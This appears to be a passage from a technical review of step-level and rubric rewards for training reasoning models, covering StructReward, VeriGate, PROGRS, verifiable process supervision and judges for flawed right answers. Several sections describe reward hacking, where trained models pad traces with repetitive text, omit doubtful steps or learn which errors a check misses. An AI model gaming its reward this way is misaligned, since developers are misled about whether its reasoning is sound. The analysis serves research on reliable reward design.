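*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies this rule to models that answer questions about images. For each training question, it takes one worked solution from VisualPRM400K, an existing collection with a label on every step, and keeps the steps labelled correct as a reference. The model has to number its steps and end each one with a boxed result. A program then checks these results in order against the reference results, allowing for different ways of writing the same number or expression and counting each reference result only once. The step score S is the number of matched steps divided by the number of steps the model wrote.

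The reward combines S with three yes-or-no checks. F is 1 if the layout is valid, A is 1 if the final answer is right, and C is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the final answer:

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,A + 0.75\,A\,S\,(1 + 0.15\,C)$$

The gate is the factor A in the last term. When the answer is wrong, A is 0 and the step score disappears. With a valid layout and a last step that agrees with the answer, the formula gives:

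| Rollout | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, whatever the steps | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right answer, no step matched | 0.10 + 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Right answer, half the steps matched | 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Right answer, every step matched | 0.35 + 0.75 × 1.15 | 1.2125 |

A right answer always scores at least 0.25 higher than a wrong one with the same layout, so good steps never make up for a wrong answer. Among right answers, the steps can add as much as 0.86, more than three times what the answer itself adds.

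To see what this does on a hard question, take a group of five wrong answers and three right ones, none of them sound, with step scores of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| Rule | Right, 3/4 matched | Right, 1/2 matched | Right, 1/4 matched | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only selection, or a penalty short of a hard gate | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
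| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StructReward | +1.85 | +1.23 | +0.61 | −0.74 |

Grading the steps keeps the training signal that the hard gate loses, and it reinforces the best of the three right answers about three times as strongly as the worst. If the step scores were 1, 1/2 and 0 instead, the right answer with no matched steps would get an advantage of almost zero, so the model would learn almost nothing from it. That seems reasonable, since the answer may have been a lucky guess.

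### Matching a reference is not the same as being valid

StructReward's step score measures agreement with one reference solution. Suppose the problem is to find the area of a trapezium with parallel sides of 3 and 6 and a height of 4. The reference solution splits it into a rectangle of area 12 and a triangle of area 6, then adds them to get 18. Another solution multiplies the average of the parallel sides, 4.5, by the height and also gets 18. Only one of its two steps matches the reference, so it scores 0.78, while a copy of the reference solution scores 1.2125. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative may receive incomplete credit. The program can also credit invalid reasoning, because it compares only the results of steps. For example, a step that gets 1/4 from 16/64 by striking out the 6s would match a reference step that simplifies the fraction correctly.

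Because the denominator of S counts the rollout's steps, an extra unmatched step lowers S. This discourages padding, but it also encourages the model to leave steps out. If the reference ends with the final answer, a rollout whose only step states that answer has one match out of one and gets the full reward of 1.2125. The answer gate can't prevent this, because the answer is right. Similarly, when Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of correct steps, their model began to skip the doubtful ones.

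The training may discourage this shortcut because it starts by fine-tuning on solutions with 3 to 12 steps, then penalizes the model during reinforcement learning for drifting away from the fine-tuned version. The paper doesn't report how long the traces were after training or how many were sound, so it's unclear whether this was enough.

On four benchmarks of questions with images, Li and colleagues raised the average accuracy of the released Qwen3-VL models from 50.8% to 54.4% for the model with two billion parameters, from 60.3% to 64.4% for the one with four billion, and from 66.2% to 70.6% for the one with eight billion. They have no baseline trained with answer-only rewards, so the gains reflect all of their training. That includes initial fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions, as well as practice at judging which of the model's own solutions were right and looking for a single step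 that a stronger language model had altered.

Removing the altered-step practice lowered the middle model's average from 64.4% to 63.0%, and removing the judging practice lowered it to 63.5%. No run removed the gate or the step score, so the results don't show whether grading the steps of right answers works better than rewarding the answer alone, or whether the gate works better than a plain sum. Reinforcement learning was also very short, at 8,000 rollouts per model, and each figure comes from one run.

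The same rule suits other tasks in which a program can check the result. *Posterior-GRPO* (2025) uses it for programming, where the model earns a reward for its reasoning only if its code succeeds.

### Using step scores when every answer is wrong

If all eight rollouts are wrong and have a valid layout, StructReward gives each of them 0.10 and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common. *VeriGate* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no right answer on 45.6% of the questions in the MATH training set, and that one pass of GRPO lowered this share to 39.9%. On a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

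When every answer to a question is wrong, VeriGate uses a process reward model to score each step. This is the reverse of StructReward's rule, and VeriGate leaves GRPO unchanged on all other questions. The value of a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same rollout. From each step's value, VeriGate subtracts the average value of all steps in the group, then divides by their standard deviation. Every token in the step gets the result as its advantage.

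Suppose a group has only two rollouts, both with wrong answers. The first has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which give values of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The second has scores of 0.6 and 0.2, which give values of 0.8 and 0.2. The five values have an average of 0.76 and a standard deviation of about 0.61, so after normalization the first rollout's steps get +1.71, +0.23 and −1.08, and the second's get +0.07 and −0.92. Training therefore encourages the first rollout's opening steps and discourages the step where it went wrong, which ordinary GRPO can't do.

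Because a step's value adds up later scores, which are between 0 and 1, an early step nearly always has a higher value than a late one, whatever their quality. If every rollout had three steps and every step scored 0.9, the first steps would get an advantage of +1.22 and the last steps −1.22. A rollout can also raise the value of its early steps by adding more steps at the end. The paper proves that VeriGate's advantages don't change if the process reward model raises or rescales all the values for a question in the same way, which rules out one kind of reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover extra steps in one rollout, because they don't change all the values in the same way.

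The paper tested versions with and without the gate. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over its six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on answers alone | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, no gate | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, with gate | 26.7 | not tested |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | not tested |
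| VeriGate without adding later scores | 25.3 | not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

Using step scores on every question made the small model worse than training on answers alone, even with VeriGate's more careful way of assigning credit. Limiting the scores to questions where every attempt was wrong made it better. With a cruder way of assigning credit, this limit made a difference of almost 17 points. Adding the answer reward to every step score on all questions, with several weights tested, gave no consistent gain.

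VeriGate improves on rewarding answers alone by about 3 points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative changes, which small benchmarks can inflate. Most of the larger model's 12% comes from AIME 2024, where it solved three problems instead of two, raising accuracy from 6.67% to 10%. About two thirds of the small model's 3 points come from one competition set, AMC. Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO that uses no step scores, averaged 26.6% on the small model, about a point below VeriGate.

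A separate test gives clearer evidence that a model can learn from the steps of wrong answers. The researchers trained the small model only on MATH questions that still had no right answer after one pass of GRPO. GRPO on answers alone averaged 14.9%, and VeriGate averaged 24.7%.

VeriGate doesn't address flawed positives, but its rule could be combined with StructReward's, because VeriGate's applies when no rollout is right and StructReward's applies when at least one is. None of these papers tested the combination.

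### Comparing wrong answers only with each other

The two rules switch the step scores on and off. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the scores on every question but stop them from favouring wrong answers overall. Their method, PROGRS, computes the usual GRPO advantage from the answers and adds a multiple of each rollout's step score. If the rollout's answer is wrong, PROGRS first subtracts the average step score of the group's wrong answers from the rollout's step score.

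In one PROGRS example, the model has to maximise a fraction in four variables. It assumes that the maximum occurs when all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The steps look orderly, so the process reward model scores the solution 0.736. The wrong answers in that group average 0.643, so PROGRS bases the solution's bonus on the difference, only 0.093. Wrong answers with better steps still get more reward than other wrong answers, but the bonuses for all the wrong answers in the group add up to zero.

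PROGRS keeps the full step score for rollouts with correct answers, so it reinforces those with better reasoning more strongly. When every rollout for a question is correct, the answer part of the advantage is zero, and each rollout gets a positive update in proportion to its step score. On these easy questions, PROGRS therefore reinforces a correct answer with flawed reasoning less than one with sound reasoning, but never trains against it.

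Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also argue, mistakenly, that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update. Adding the same bonus to every rollout for a question has no effect on average, but adding it only to the wrong ones makes wrong answers more likely. The subtraction is useful because it removes that effect.

The PROGRS experiments trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. With eight rollouts per question, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 69.7% and 52.0% for answer-only training with 16 rollouts. On AIME 2024, a version without the subtraction did as well as the full method, though 30 problems are too few to detect small differences.

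### A rubric in place of the answer check

Mang and colleagues dropped the answer reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. The example that guides it gives one point for choosing a strategy, six for calculating and verifying what the strategy needs, and three for drawing the conclusion properly. The instructions require a rubric that works for any valid method, so the trapezium solution that lost credit under StructReward shouldn't lose it here. Other criteria target specific flaws. For example, a rubric must require an explicit link between steps, which penalises an answer that appears without justification.

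Gemini then scores sample solutions against these rubrics, and a four-billion-parameter model learns to predict the scores. During reinforcement learning, this smaller model scores each rollout, and its score divided by ten replaces the reward of 1 or 0 for the answer.

Unless the reward requires a correct final answer, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one. A careful solution that reaches a wrong answer through a slip near the end might lose only two points out of ten and score 0.8. A right answer with almost no support might score 0.3. The marking model is given the problem, the rubric and the solution, so the reference answer affects the reward only if the rubric contains it.

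Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems, once with answer rewards and once with rubric rewards. The rubric-trained model did better on all four mathematics benchmarks, whether the score counted only right answers or also required sound reasoning. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has a right answer and reasoning accepted by Gemini, which also wrote the rubrics. On AIME 2024, the rubric-trained model scored 62.6% and the answer-trained model scored 26.7%. When only a right answer was required, the scores were about 84% and about 58%.

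Pass@1024 measures whether a model can solve a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that writes a sound solution once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64% chance of passing on that problem. A large rise therefore shows that the model can solve more problems, but it is weaker evidence of how often its solutions are sound.

The kinds of flaw also changed. These are counts of flaws in right-answer solutions from the two models:

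| Type of flaw | Answer rewards | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, but errors that don't affect the answer became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make a small mistake in otherwise coherent work. If they are right, a grade is more informative here than a pass/fail check, which would count a small mistake and a miracle step as the same failure.

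The counts leave out any solution that Gemini gave full marks, because Mang and colleagues wanted to study the flaws that the rubric reward could influence. A model that learned to write flawed solutions that still got full marks would therefore look better in this table than it should.

Solutions also got longer during rubric training. Mang and colleagues argue that the model wasn't simply padding them to get higher marks, because longer solutions were slightly less likely to pass verification (correlation −0.24). But that correlation would also appear if hard problems needed longer solutions. They don't report the relevant test, which is whether longer solutions got higher marks from the model that set the reward.

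These results are surprisingly good for training that relies entirely on a learned marker. In the *VeriGate* experiments, replacing the answer reward with multiplied step scores cut the small model's accuracy by more than half. Generic, tidy-looking steps probably satisfy a process reward model more easily than a rubric written for each problem. The rubric run also lasted only 200 training steps. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed marker may start to misjudge solutions as the model changes, and they didn't test longer training.

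### Adding checked claims to the answer reward

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the answer reward and add a second reward for claims in the trace that a program can check. They call this method verifiable process supervision (VPS) and test it mainly on choosing the best move in a chess position.

Training starts by fine-tuning the model on 10,000 artificial traces built from the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Each trace covers three moves in a fixed format. For each move, it lists whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, who is ahead and by how much, the chance of winning, and the likely continuation. It ends with the chosen move, the one with the highest chance of winning. Because the format is fixed, a program can extract each claim and check it against the rules of chess or Stockfish's figures.

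During reinforcement learning, the reward is the sum of a format reward, a reward for the chosen move and an average of the claim scores. The move reward is a small network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance of winning after the move. Numerical claims that are nearly correct also earn partial credit. A win-rate claim, for instance, gets nearly full credit if it is within a fraction of a percentage point and none if it is off by 10 points or more.

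The rewards are added together and none is conditional on another, so accurate commentary can make up for a worse move. A move worth 0.9 with claims that average 0.3 earns 1.2 before the format reward, while a move worth 0.6 with claims that average 0.7 earns 1.3.

VPS also changes the weights in the average during training. It tracks how well the model does on each kind of claim and gives more weight to those with the most room to improve. The model learned to recognise checks within about 50 training steps, so the weight of that claim fell from one seventh to a minimum of 0.05. Predicting the continuation stayed hard, and its weight rose to 0.24. Adaptive weights helped most when the model had learned more chess beforehand. After fine-tuning on a million positions, they cut the win-rate error by 15% compared with fixed weights, but the benefit was modest after fine-tuning on 10,000.

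The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's figure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest.

| Training | Best move chosen | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on the move alone | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
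| VPS | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |

Rewarding the move alone more than doubled accuracy but made the stated reasoning worse. VPS reached the same accuracy with better reasoning. The difference in reasoning was larger in a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Training on the move alone cut its consistency from 0.978 to 0.312, while VPS kept it at 0.985, and accuracy was again about equal. Both runs began from the same fine-tuned model, so the output format can't explain the difference, though it might in the PRoSFI experiments with a formal prover.

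Part of the decline under answer-only training comes from missing claims, because Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as the largest possible error. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ended answer-only training with an error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0, probably because it had stopped stating win rates. It still chose the best move 54.6% of the time. A trace that omits its estimates is less useful to a reader, but it misleads less than one with false estimates.

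Kim and colleagues also changed the win rates in finished traces so that a different move had the highest one, then had each model choose again. The VPS model's choice changed in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on the move alone. The VPS model's choice therefore depended much more on what it had written, which is partly what the consistency reward trains it to do.

The lack of a gate did no visible harm, whereas Ye and colleagues lost accuracy when they added the average score of a process reward model. The difference is probably due to the kind of check, since it is hard to raise a score through style when a program compares the stated win rate with the engine's figure. When Kim and colleagues replaced the program with GPT-4o-mini, a language model that rated the reasoning as a whole, the trained model often rambled as if thinking aloud. Two other language models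 rated its reasoning well below that of the VPS model. Using GPT-4o-mini also added about 25% to training time, compared with about 3% for VPS with the engine's analysis computed in advance.

The pattern held on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Here the program checked whether each calculation in the trace was correct and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

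| Training | Right answer | Correct calculations | Answer matches conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on the answer alone | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| VPS | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

With only the consistency check, the share of correct calculations still reached 0.863, so the two checks overlap. Neither establishes that a trace is sound. A chess engine provides reference values for most claims in a chess trace, but in a word problem the arithmetic can be correct even if the model chose the wrong quantities. Puduppully and Iyer measured this gap.

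## How reliable the step check has to be

Every kind of step check misses some flaws, and most also reject some valid work. The two errors harm training in different ways, so they need separate measures. *Recall* is the share of flawed positives that a check flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound traces that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged traces that are actually flawed.

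### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | What it can judge | Usual errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | Any written step, as a score | Gives high scores to familiar-looking or repetitive text | One pass over the trace, with no new text to write |
| Language-model judge | Whole arguments, including missing cases | Flags trivial faults, overlooks gaps between steps | Writes an analysis of each trace, often longer than the trace |
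| Rule or program | Only the claims it can extract, such as calculations | Misses everything outside the rule | Usually small, but running code can be slow |
| Formal proof checker | Steps that someone or something has translated into logic | Rejects valid steps when the translation or proof search fails | The translation, which also loses usable traces |

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid formal step. Its false acceptances happen when the formal statement doesn't match the prose beside it, as with the Lean proofs that had little to do with the model's written reasoning.

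Not all process reward models score steps for validity. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trains one to estimate the chance that each step puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has. The training rule assumes that a solution with a right answer contains no such step, so the model learns to approve every step in it, even an invalid one such as striking out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. A model trained this way can help steer a search towards right answers, but it learns to overlook flawed positives.

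Automatic checks also vary in speed. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers and 552.4 seconds to run the tests on 1,024 programs, using 64 workers for each. Partly for this reason, they trained on mathematics and programming separately.

### Scores on flawed solutions with right answers

Ding and colleagues built a test set, FlawedPositiveBench, from the solutions with correct answers in ProcessBench, an existing benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning. They compared process reward models with language-model judges. "Thinking" means the judge reasons at length before giving its verdict. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of sound traces that a check flags for every 100 flawed traces in the set.

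| Check | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 flawed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 76.6 | 83.5 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 74.3 | 91.0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (judge) | 69.4 | 97.9 | 43 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking (judge) | 89.2 | 84.3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking (judge) | 85.1 | 90.8 | 16 |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B (judge, trained for this task) | 87.5 | 91.4 | 13 |

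Qwen3-4B-Instruct misses only two in a hundred flawed traces, but it does so by flagging many traces, including sound ones. FAPO-GenRM-4B, which Ding and colleagues trained from it, misses nine and raises less than a third as many false alarms. The larger process reward model, with about ten times the parameters of the smaller one, catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms.

Ding and colleagues report an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 82.0 for Qwen3-4B with thinking, but the precision and recall they list give 86.7. If the precision and recall are right, this four-billion-parameter model, with no special training as a judge, comes within three points of the trained judge, which scored 89.4. The case for training a special judge would then depend more on speed, since a thinking model writes much longer analyses.

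### Training a judge to find the first error

To train FAPO-GenRM-4B, Ding and colleagues needed many right-answer solutions with the first error marked:

1. Llama and Qwen models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters wrote several solutions to each of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a mathematics training set.
2. Ding and colleagues kept the solutions with right answers.
3. Qwen3-32B read each solution three times and named the first step with an error, or reported none. A solution stayed in the set only if all three readings agreed exactly. This left about 85,000.
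4. Qwen3-4B-Instruct then learned by reinforcement learning to give the same verdicts.

The judge's reward is +1 for correctly saying whether a solution is flawed and −1 otherwise. If it correctly calls a solution flawed, its reward drops by the distance between the step it named and the true first error, divided by the number of steps. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4, for example, naming step 4 earns 1, naming step 9 earns 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, and finding no error earns −1.

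The reward includes the second part because a judge can easily guess a yes-or-no verdict. If a judge correctly calls a solution flawed but gives a bad reason, its judgement is itself a flawed positive, and rewarding only the verdict would reinforce it. The distance penalty also tolerates small labelling errors, since a judge that names the step next to the marked one loses little reward.

The finished judge had a higher F1 than its teacher, Qwen3-32B, which scored 87.8. Requiring three matching readings probably helped, because it removes cases where the teacher's judgments were inconsistent. It can't remove mistakes that the teacher makes every time. If Qwen3-32B always marks a certain valid shortcut as wrong, all three readings agree and the smaller judge learns to make the same mistake.

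Ding and colleagues then used either the trained judge or the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct to penalize flawed positives while training a reasoning model. The trained judge produced the more accurate reasoning model. They take this as evidence that small improvements in detection help, but false alarms on their benchmark fell by more than two thirds, which is not small. The trained judge also had lower recall, so the benefit probably came from penalizing fewer sound traces.

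### One hundred right answers

Suppose a model has produced 100 right answers, of which 30 are flawed. The table shows what three imaginary checks would do with them.

| Check | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flawed traces that pass | Sound traces lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 40% | 0.6 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 51% |
| Balanced | 90% | 10% | 3 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 79% |
| Lenient | 60% | 5% | 12 of 30 | 3.5 of 70 | 84% |

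The strict check keeps only 43 of the original 100 traces, almost none of them flawed. The lenient check keeps 78 or 79, of which about 15% are flawed. For a step filter, the choice between them depends on how easily developers can sample more traces.

A reward penalty is different, because a false alarm doesn't just remove a sound trace but marks it down. Under FAPO's penalty λ, if the errors fall at random, a flawed positive earns 1 − λ × recall on average, and a sound trace earns 1 − λ × false-alarm rate. The average gap between them is

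$$\lambda \times (\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

A perfect check would make the gap λ. The balanced check makes it 0.80λ, the strict one 0.58λ and the lenient one 0.55λ. So a check with random errors still favours sound traces as long as its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate, but the errors reduce the penalty's average effect and add noise. The process reward model that Ye and colleagues used in PROF is weak by this measure. Their rule dropped 66% of the flawed solutions and 44% of the sound ones, so a penalty based on it would have about a fifth of its intended effect.

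### Precision changes with the share of flawed traces

Precision depends on the traces as well as on the check. With a flawed share of s,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times s}{\text{recall} \times s + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-s)}$$

The balanced check has a precision of 79% when 30% of right answers are flawed. If only 8% are flawed, its precision falls to 44%, because of every 100 right answers it catches about 7 flawed traces and wrongly flags about 9 sound ones. The check itself is the same, but it has fewer flawed traces to catch and more sound ones to flag by mistake.

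Measurements by Mang and colleagues show the same thing. They compared the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as a judge, with those of human annotators on 859 right-answer solutions. The rates below come from their counts:

| Problems | Flawed share | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 14% | 100% | 18% | 47% |
| AIME | 41% | 97% | 19% | 78% |
| AMC | 45% | 98% | 13% | 86% |
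| OlympiadBench | 53% | 95% | 16% | 87% |
| All | 35% | 97% | 17% | 76% |

Recall and the false-alarm rate vary little between sets, but precision ranges from 47% to 87%. On MATH, more than half of Gemini's error flags were wrong.

Of the 388 solutions Gemini called flawed, the annotators considered 93 sound, or about one in four. Mang and colleagues nevertheless say that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations. They report a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 83.2%, but those figures measure how well it recognises *sound* solutions.

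F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare for the same reason. With flawed traces as the target, Gemini's F1 is 0.64 on MATH and 0.91 on OlympiadBench. Mang and colleagues also compared three small detectors on a common set of solutions:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-4B, with the types of flaw listed in its prompt | 0.549 |
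| Their rubric-based marker | 0.693 |

The rubric did best, but its score of 0.693 can't be compared with FAPO-GenRM-4B's 0.894 on FlawedPositiveBench. The process reward model did very badly, scoring 0.381. A detector that flagged every solution would score 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of solutions that are flawed, and this is above 0.381 if at least 24% are flawed. Mang and colleagues also set the cut-offs for the marker and the process reward model at the values that gave the best detection.

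A rubric may help because it leaves the judge less to decide. Human reviewers checked 1,320 of the grades that Gemini had assigned with a rubric and thought 12 were too high and 7 too low. Without a rubric, Gemini disagreed with the annotators on 102 of the 859 solutions. The first test was easier, since reviewers only had to decide whether a grade followed from the rubric, and a rubric can leave out something that matters. Using a rubric also saves computation. Mang and colleagues needed one Gemini call per problem to write the rubric, and estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200.

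### Valid work that a check rejects

Random false alarms mostly add noise. In a group of eight sound traces, a judge with Gemini's 17% false-alarm rate flags at least one about 77% of the time, and GRPO then strongly lowers the probability of any flagged trace. Over many groups, though, every sound trace is equally likely to be flagged, so these updates tend to cancel out.

The check's errors don't cancel when it is harsher on some valid solutions than on others. Suppose a judge flags a valid but unusual method 50% of the time, and flawed solutions that resemble a textbook's only 40% of the time. The flawed solutions then earn more reward on average, and the model learns to prefer them. The judge's overall recall could still be high if it catches most other flaws, so a benchmark score wouldn't reveal the problem. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed marker may undervalue valid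 methods that the model discovers later.

Whether a trace that corrects its own mistakes passes the step check depends on the judge's instructions. Mang and colleagues told Gemini not to count an error that the solution itself corrects. Ding and colleagues told their judge to report the earliest paragraph with an error, with no such exception. The stricter instruction fits Ding and colleagues' view of answers that depend on many corrections.

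Forgiving corrected errors also carries a risk, because a model can acknowledge an error without fixing it. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.3 70B had to find a number k from a condition on the roots of a cubic equation. It derived k³ − 6k² + 24k − 35 = 0, where the third term should have been 12k. It tried k = 5, got 60 instead of 0, admitted a mistake, then tried 5 again and got 60 again. It still gave 5 as its answer, which is right because 5 solves the correct equation. The trace contains several admissions of error but no repair, so a judge that excused every acknowledged error would accept it.

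A step check reduces the yield of usable solutions on hard questions, and false alarms reduce it further. If the check wrongly rejects 20% of sound solutions, the chance of keeping at least one from eight attempts falls from 57% to 49% for a model that writes a sound solution in a tenth of its attempts. For a model that succeeds half of the time, it falls only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

Mang and colleagues' counts suggest that a judge isn't necessarily harsher on hard questions, since Gemini's false-alarm rate was about the same on OlympiadBench as on MATH. Its flags were more often correct on OlympiadBench because more of the solutions there were flawed. But a mistaken flag does more harm on a hard question, so a developer could use a milder rule for questions that have few right answers. A penalty short of a hard gate already works this way.

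False alarms are difficult to measure on the hardest questions. When Mang and colleagues' annotators classified the flaws in their small model's solutions, they set aside four problems because they couldn't follow them or weren't sure what was correct. A check's measured error rates therefore tend to reflect questions that people can judge with confidence.

### Wrong rewards in programming

Programming offers direct evidence of what both errors do, because developers can choose good or bad tests. Chen and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to solve competition programming problems, and paid a reward only if the code passed every test. Weak tests let wrong code earn the reward, much as a missed flaw does. Faulty tests refuse correct code, as a false alarm refuses a sound trace. Chen and colleagues tried adding each kind to the training data:

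- For wrongly withheld rewards, they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify, or whose official solution failed its own tests. The model stopped improving early and settled at a lower accuracy.
- For wrongly given rewards, they added problems with weak tests, including some from the training set of DeepCoder, another programming model. Accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training.

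Chen and colleagues suspect that faulty tests taught the model to abandon correct algorithms, so it no longer had them when similar problems came up in the evaluation. They think weak tests taught it to ignore unusual inputs or to write brute-force programs that are too slow.

Both kinds of error were systematic. A test that always misses the same unusual input rewards the same bad habit every time, so the results are weak evidence about random errors. The added problems may also have differed from the originals in ways other than the quality of their tests. Answer-only selection already rewards every flawed positive, so a step check that misses some leaves part of an existing problem unsolved, while a false alarm creates a new problem. The stalled run is therefore the closer parallel to the risk of adding a step check, and the sudden drop resembles the risk of leaving it out.

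Chen and colleagues avoided these errors in their main runs by selecting problems strictly. They removed problems with several acceptable outputs, because a simple comparison could reject correct code, and chose tests that covered unusual and extreme inputs. They also dropped every problem that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts. This filtering left 8,520 problems and made the rewards more reliable, but like a strict step check, it removed some of the questions from which a strong model might have learned most.

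### Why a fixed check gets worse

A check can lose accuracy during training even if nobody changes it, because the traces change.

The most visible cause is that the model learns to exploit the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several fixed reward models and no answer reward. With two of them, an ordinary process reward model and one that ranks steps by their expected value, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The model began to write long, repetitive text, and a measure of repetition nearly reached its maximum. Ye and colleagues saw similar padding when they added step scores to the answer reward.

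Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Zhang and colleagues' own reward model scored 48.5%, against 36.9% with the ordinary process reward model. They attribute the improvement to the link between each step's reward and the final outcome. The form of the reward probably helps too, because each step earns the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. Ding and colleagues instead rewarded the proportion of correct steps, which their model raised by leaving out the doubtful ones.

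A check's recall also falls as training removes the flawed positives it catches. Suppose 90% of a model's flawed positives are of a kind the check always catches and 10% are of a kind it always misses, so its recall is 90%. If training removes the first kind completely, only the second kind remains and recall drops to zero.

GRPO speeds this up on hard questions. In a group with three flawed positives and five wrong answers, answer-only selection gives each flawed positive an advantage of +1.29. If a hard gate catches two of the three, the third becomes the only rewarded trace in the group, and its advantage rises to +2.65, about twice what it would be with no check.

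Precision falls at the same time, because flawed traces become rarer. Their share fell from 26% to 8% in Ye and colleagues' audits. With that drop, the precision of a judge with Gemini's recall and false-alarm rate would fall from 67% to 33%, so two out of three penalties late in training would land on sound traces. A developer could reduce this by raising the threshold for a flag as training goes on, or by lowering λ.

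Retraining the check on the model's newer traces is the obvious remedy, but whether it works depends on where the new labels come from. PRIME, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, uses checkable answers to update its reward model throughout training. Labels based on answers mark a trace as good even if it reaches the right answer through flawed steps, so these updates can correct a reward model that has begun to favour wrong answers but can't teach it to find bad steps. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PRIME averaged 44.5% over the six benchmarks, while two methods with fixed reward models averaged 46.7% and 49.7%. All three also used answer rewards. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that updating is useless, only that a fixed reward model can do well when it is used with an answer check.

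Labels for the steps take more compute to produce. FAPO-GenRM-4B's training set alone required at least 255,000 readings by Qwen3-32B, three for each solution that was kept. Repeating this during training would take a lot of compute, and the new judge would still inherit Qwen3-32B's fixed tendencies. Mang and colleagues leave the development of a judge that adapts along with the model to future work.

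A cheaper precaution is to have people periodically audit a sample of traces, though this gets harder as the model improves. If 8% of correct answers have flawed reasoning, an audit of 500 correct answers will contain about 40 flawed traces. With a sample that small, an estimate of 90% for the step check's recall has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Programs and proof checkers don't drift in the same way, since the model's style has little effect on them. The model can still learn to satisfy the rule without doing what the developers wanted, as the weak programming tests show, but gaps in a program are easier to find and close. A developer who sees wrong code pass can add the missing test, whereas fixing a similar gap in a learned judge takes new labels and more training. Programs can check only the claims they can extract from the trace. They have no simple way to test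 a sentence in a geometry proof that says the other case is similar.

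## Whether the traces are sounder or only pass the check

A model trained to satisfy a step check usually scores higher on that check. It may be reasoning better, or it may have learned which errors the check misses. Telling these apart requires a measurement that wasn't used in training, and few studies include one.

### Human raters and school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first broad comparison of training on answers with training on steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model gets wrong, separately from trace error, the share of right answers with at least one incorrect step. To estimate trace error, two raters checked each of 200 right-answer solutions per model for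 a major mistake, defined as a step that states something false or that the solution would have to undo to reach the right answer.

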